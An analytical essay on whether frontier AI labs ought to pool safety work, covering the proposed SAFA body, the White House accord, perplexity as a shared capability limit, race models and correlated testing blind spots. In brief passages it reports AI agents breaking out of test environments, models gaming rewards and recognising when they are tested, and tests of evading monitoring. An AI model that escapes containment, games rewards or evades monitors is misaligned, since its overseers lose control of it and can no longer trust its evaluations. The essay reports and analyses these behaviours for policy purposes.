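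Most of SAFA's planned functions require labs to give up very little. A small office could write an incident form, publish a standard and keep a list of approved auditors. Each lab would keep its own chips, staff and models, and pay its own auditor. The labs would pool some expertise and agree to some common rules, but the reports don't mention a joint research budget, a shared cluster or a joint safety research staff.

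Common rules could still be useful. Outside teams have just begun to work inside OpenAI, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. A certification scheme could set those standards by specifying what every auditor must be able to see. But if only the labs wrote the scheme, they might well make today's restrictions the standard.

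The biggest open question is whether SAFA would run tests itself. CAISI already tests frontier models, but some members of the working group thought it needed more resources for increasingly complex evaluations and wanted to add them. How SAFA and CAISI would divide the work was undecided.

A testing body would need much more from the labs than a certifying body would. If it employed 100 testers who used AI agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, the agents alone would cost about $60 million a year at list prices. That is 20 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. The labs could easily afford this, but they would find it harder to lend experienced staff, and harder still to give one organisation early access to three competing models.

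Nguyen and colleagues, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed splitting these jobs between organisations. Neutral donors would pay for the standards, so that no AI company's money influenced what counts as safe. Companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. Each lab would sign a multi-year agreement that linked its funding with access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

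This would be a sensible way to pool money without letting donors assess themselves. But federal law gives brokers little choice but to pay FINRA and open their records, whereas a lab that disliked SAFA could apparently leave. Without a government supervisor, SAFA would be closer to a second Frontier Model Forum with more demanding tasks. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations without solving the problem.

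Competition law would probably limit SAFA too, because a private body that told its members when they could release products would face more legal risk than one that certified auditors.

### The White House accord

While the three labs were planning SAFA, the White House chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

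Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that these controls worked, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports. The only joint work in the document is an agreement to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

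Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But it isn't legally binding, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

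On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and each will aim for its board committee to meet and review compliance, according to CNA (2026).

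These deadlines could improve safety inside each company without pooling anything. Six companies may hire six auditors who use different methods. If one auditor finds twice as many faults as another, outsiders will not know whether its client is less safe or its tests are better. SAFA could make the results comparable, but Meta and Nvidia have signed only the accord.

Both companies have resisted closer coordination. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had rejected calls to coordinate safety standards across the industry and thought companies should be responsible for their own products. The accord follows that principle closely, and he welcomed it as "a significant positive step". Meta seems to object more to central control than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has warned that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself without limits, according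 to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

In September, Huang went further and called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the industry, so a coordinated slowdown could cost it a great deal. Nvidia supports some joint safety work and leads an alliance that shares open-source security tools, but those tools don't restrict how fast anyone can build AI.

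### A common yardstick

A joint body would also need a method of measuring models that all the labs accept. A recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how hard it is to agree on one, even for companies that say they want common limits.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

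OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Over that seemingly small drop, the models went from fluent conversation to major results in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki wanted labs to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI better. OpenAI's leaders backed shared limits again on 30 November. Altman also suggested that talks about perplexity could help fulfil the White House accord's promise to develop common standards.

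Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for releasing the data and published Anthropic's own loss curves, but argued that loss alone would be a poor limit. Labs first train a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which can make it far more capable without changing that loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported his comparison of four OpenAI models, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests:

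| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The same problem appeared with three Anthropic models, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warned that labs could game the measure, and that a limit on text prediction might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing its task. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining scored somewhat better on misaligned behaviour, though Kaplan cautioned that they were also better at recognising tests.

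He preferred a combination of measures: ability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build its successor. The combination would be harder to game than a single number, but harder for several companies to agree on. Counting the computing operations used in training would be simpler, but Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the laws of California and New York.

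Even comparing losses poses technical problems. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that labs divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one model's software divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the labs would also need to use the same test document, one that none of them had trained on.

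An outside body could keep such documents secret and test every lab's models on them. It would need the token probabilities of unreleased models, which labs might be reluctant to reveal because they make a model easier to copy. Even if every lab agreed, the test would still have given GPT-4o and o3 almost the same result.

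## Would pooling make AI safer?

Pooling might not make the public safer even if labs agreed on a neutral body, a good metric and a generous budget. Labs might use the results to release stronger models sooner, or all come to rely on one test and miss the same fault. Nobody has measured whether joint work has reduced accidents at AI labs, so the answer depends mostly on theory, simple arithmetic and a few experiments.

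### What the public could gain

Pooling would cut duplicated work. If six labs each spent $3 million testing whether AI helps novices grow a virus, they would spend $18 million on nearly the same question. One joint $3 million trial would leave $15 million for other questions.

Fixes would also spread faster. Suppose a jailbreak works on six companies' models, and each company working alone would need six months on average to find it. If they search independently and each company's chance of finding it stays the same from week to week, the first will find it after one month on average. Immediate sharing would therefore cut the average delay from six months to one.

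Labs have similar problems at similar times. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had broken out of test environments.

Common tests would make labs easier to compare. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings Institution, 2024) argued that the market should reward companies that exceed a minimum safety standard. Customers can do this only if they can identify those companies, but each lab now mostly reports results from tests it designed itself.

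Developers with small safety teams probably have the most to gain. A start-up with five safety researchers cannot write good tests for biology, hacking and deception, but it could run tests that others have written. The public would gain too, since a careless developer endangers everyone.

### A lab that feels safer may move faster

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. A lab that would not release a model with a 20% chance of causing a disaster might release it if better safeguards cut the chance to 15%. The safeguards would work, but the public would face a 15% risk from a model that otherwise would not have been released.

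In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) worked out when pooling does more harm than good. In their model, two states race to use a risky technology. In each round, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. Once it knows enough, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt the rival too. States may learn more each round by chance, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology without risk. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's by *e*, the enmity between the two states, which is between 0 and 1.

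In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states always use it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait. Above about 20%, neither state has to use its most powerful version before it has mastered the technology.

The effect is easiest to calculate when both states are at the middle level. With the same settings, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster and a 45% chance of winning at each attempt. The total risk that the race ends in disaster is then:

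| Risk of the powerful version, per use | Total risk at enmity 0.3 | Total risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.7% | 23% |
| 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3, cutting the powerful version's risk from 22% to 18% more than doubles the total risk, because both states switch from the weaker version to the powerful one. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to bring the total below where it started. At an enmity of 0.6, both states use the powerful version even at 22% risk, so any reduction in its risk lowers the total.

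The proof of this pattern covers tied states. It requires that the weaker version have a low enough risk of disaster and a chance of ending the race that is neither very high nor very low. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in numerical calculations where one state was ahead. They also assumed that rivals would settle on the least dangerous course that each was willing to stick to, but real rivals may settle on a more dangerous one.

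The model is about states, but later work on companies reaches similar conclusions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever only if the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

Some people at the labs already link speed to safety. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who hoped labs would slow down voluntarily until the industry had established "shared safety bars". Labs that met those bars would presumably speed up again, which would be reasonable if the bars were high enough. The 18% row in the table shows what could happen if they were too low.

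Pooling can also reduce enmity, and in this model lower enmity never raises the risk. Suppose joint work lowered enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 and cut the powerful version's risk from 22% to 18%. The total risk would fall from 23% to 19%, so cooperation would still help. But the total would fall further, to 8.7%, if enmity dropped without the technical improvement.

The objection is also much weaker against joint work that finds dangers than against joint work that reduces them, because a test that reveals a new flaw makes a lab feel less safe. Fladgate reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns, after a month of disclosures about escaped agents. This is only one case, but it suggests that bad news can slow a lab down even in a close race.

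Joint testing could still affect the race by revealing how strong each lab's models are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that either know or don't know one another's capabilities. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover a narrow one cut safety drastically to win. With some exceptions, public information was less risky than private information in the model. That is mildly encouraging for joint testing, but the leading labs are close together, which is when the information does most harm.

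### Tests that miss the same flaws

If every lab uses the same test, they will all miss whatever it misses. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of serious flaws. If the tests are independent, a flaw that gets past one is no more likely than usual to get past the other, so together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. A single joint test with twice the budget might miss 10%, more than twice as many.

Real tests probably aren't independent, because researchers at different labs read the same papers, change employers, and use similar AI models to write and grade their tests. If the second test misses half of the flaws the first one missed (a correlation of 0.375 between their misses), the pair misses 10%, the same as the joint test. If it misses 70% of them, the pair misses 14% and the joint test is better.

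But when OpenAI and Anthropic work separately, each runs only its own test on its own models, so in this example 20% of the flaws get through at each company.

| Arrangement | Flaws missed if the tests are independent | Flaws missed if the second test misses 70% of what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab runs only its own test | 20% | 20% |
| The labs build one joint test | 10% | 10% |
| The labs run both tests on every model | 4% | 14% |

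Getting the lowest figure in the table therefore requires some pooling. The labs have to design their tests separately and then let each other use them. Each lab then runs two tests, so this costs more than the joint test if tests are expensive to run, but little more if most of the expense is in designing them.

Labs would also have to act on a warning from either test. If they acted only when both independent tests found the flaw, they would miss 36% of flaws, more than with one test alone. Acting on either warning means more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, the two together would wrongly flag nearly 10%.

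Nobody knows how much the labs' blind spots overlap, though the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests the overlap is only partial. Labs could measure it by planting 100 known flaws in a model and asking two teams to look for them separately. If each team missed 20 flaws, and 14 of those were missed by both, a joint test like the one in the example would be the better choice.

Evaluators' access matters as well as their test design. According to Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said outside evaluators need to interview a lab's employees because "they tell you what you're missing". Two outside teams that see only the documents a lab selects are likely to miss the same things, even if their methods differ.

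### Safety methods that make models stronger

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, the 2017 work on learning from human preferences later helped turn text predictors into popular chatbots. The public need not care if competing developers lose money by sharing such methods, but wider use of more capable AI might cause more accidents.

For example, a shared training method might cut accidents per task by 30% and make agents useful enough that customers give them 50% more tasks. Total accidents would then rise by 5%, because 0.7 × 1.5 is 1.05. If the method halved accidents per task, the total would fall by 25% despite the extra use.

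This danger is small for many safety practices. Background checks on staff, procedures for assessing risks, and rules that stop one employee from releasing a model alone would hardly help anyone build a stronger AI, and red-teaming methods mostly reveal faults.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities need more care because they can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model, and a developer can use them as a training target. Overly detailed incident reports carry a similar risk. Anyone who reads that agents broke out of a test environment by working together learns that agents can do this. Alignment methods are the hardest to separate from capabilities.

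A joint programme would share safety methods with all its members, including the least careful. That member might use a shared training method to build stronger agents and ignore the advice on monitoring them. Whether this raises the overall risk depends partly on how far that member is behind the others.

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that is far behind gives up, while one that is close enough to have a chance may gamble. The outcome depends on the product of enmity and the chance that the less advanced technology ends the race at a given attempt. If this product is above a threshold, the laggard cuts corners, and helping it catch up makes the race safer. If it is below the threshold, the laggard waits, and the same help makes the race more dangerous. Neither state takes any risk before mastering the technology if the product is no more than twice the disaster risk of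 using a version one level below the best a state can build. The proof assumes that cautious use carries little risk, that full use carries a moderate one, and that knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who fell behind in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The experiment supports the idea that laggards take more risks, but it is weaker evidence of how much more, because the players were not running AI companies.

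Sharing capabilities with a laggard can therefore help, but it is risky because nobody can measure enmity between labs well enough to know which side of the threshold they are on. Labs could reduce the risk by attaching conditions. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but if the rewards for winning are high, it works only when the gap between the rivals is moderate. For instance, a lab leading by a few months might share a method for controlling agents only with developers that agreed to keep humans in charge of training new models.

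### Rules that shut out smaller developers

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, chief executive Aidan Gomez argued against letting the leading labs write common rules. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies deciding what they should be, an arrangement he called a cartel.

Gomez's main precedent was credit rating. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. The agencies also took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. According to Gomez, there were still only three agencies 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cited European carmakers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were too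 complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service.

The rating agencies are a warning for SAFA, which may certify auditors that the labs would pay. A short official list of auditors could protect both the auditors and their clients from competition. Gomez has his own interest in this, because Cohere competes with the leading labs. But his argument doesn't depend on whether the labs mean well, since even sincere experts may write standards around the methods and staff they already have.

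The cost of compliance could exclude companies even without an explicit ban. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, reported that Anthropic had hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Few start-ups could afford that if it became the norm. According to 李, critics of SAFA similarly worry that open-source developers might struggle to take part in setting its standards.

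Open-weight developers could not comply with a seemingly neutral rule that companies must be able to withdraw a faulty model, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published. The inability to recall them is also a real danger, which the rule would address. For such a standard to be fair, its proponents would have to show that the risk justified the burden, and the leading labs, which sell closed models, should not be the only ones to judge that.

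Joint work can also favour insiders by giving them better tools. Project Glasswing, an Anthropic-led consortium, uses the company's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. As aicentral pointed out, the consortium's members get exclusive access to Mythos Preview and share sensitive technical information. Restricting a powerful hacking tool is sensible, but companies outside the consortium have to defend themselves without it.

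Some supporters of joint standards accept much of this criticism. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept AI companies' offer to help set common standards, but add officials and civil society to the process and make the results binding. In a 2024 article, Brookings also argued that companies can cooperate on safety without exchanging prices or business plans. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, donates to Brookings, although the think tank denies that donations influenced the 2024 article.

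This is closer to Gomez's position than the word "cartel" suggests. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wanted solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. He and Brookings both want governments involved, and they seem to differ mainly on whether it is safe to start from a proposal by the leading companies.

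A less comfortable reply is that fewer competitors might be safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues usually gives a similar result. But this argument would justify almost any barrier to entry, and having fewer competitors leaves more power with those that remain. Excluded developers may also keep building AI without the shared fixes. The Nvidia-led alliance has already proposed its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

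### Which kinds of pooling hold up best

Sharing warnings about flaws and near-misses is the best form of pooling. A warning is unlikely to make a lab feel safe enough to speed up, and it reveals little about how to build a stronger model if the sender leaves out unnecessary detail. It also leaves each lab free to design its own tests. The labs could pass warnings to smaller developers too, perhaps after a short delay if knowing about the flaw would help attackers.

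Running each other's tests works nearly as well if the labs design them separately and an outsider can see the results. Smaller developers should be able to use the less hazardous tests and submit their own. Joint research funds also work well if they support several competing approaches and publish what they can. The Alignment Project is closer to this than a fund that backed only one technique would be.

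Shared training methods are a harder case. Labs should be most willing to share methods that greatly reduce accidents but add little to a model's capabilities, such as tools for monitoring agents. If a method both reduces accidents and makes models more capable, labs could wait to share it until the safety benefit is large, or require recipients to accept limits on how they use it.

A single release standard written by the leading labs is the kind of pooling with the most doubtful safety benefit. Labs could treat a pass as permission to speed up, train their models specifically to pass its tests, and keep out competitors that could not afford the testing. Governments could reduce these risks by supervising the standard, opening it to any developer, and requiring each model to pass additional tests that its maker has never seen.
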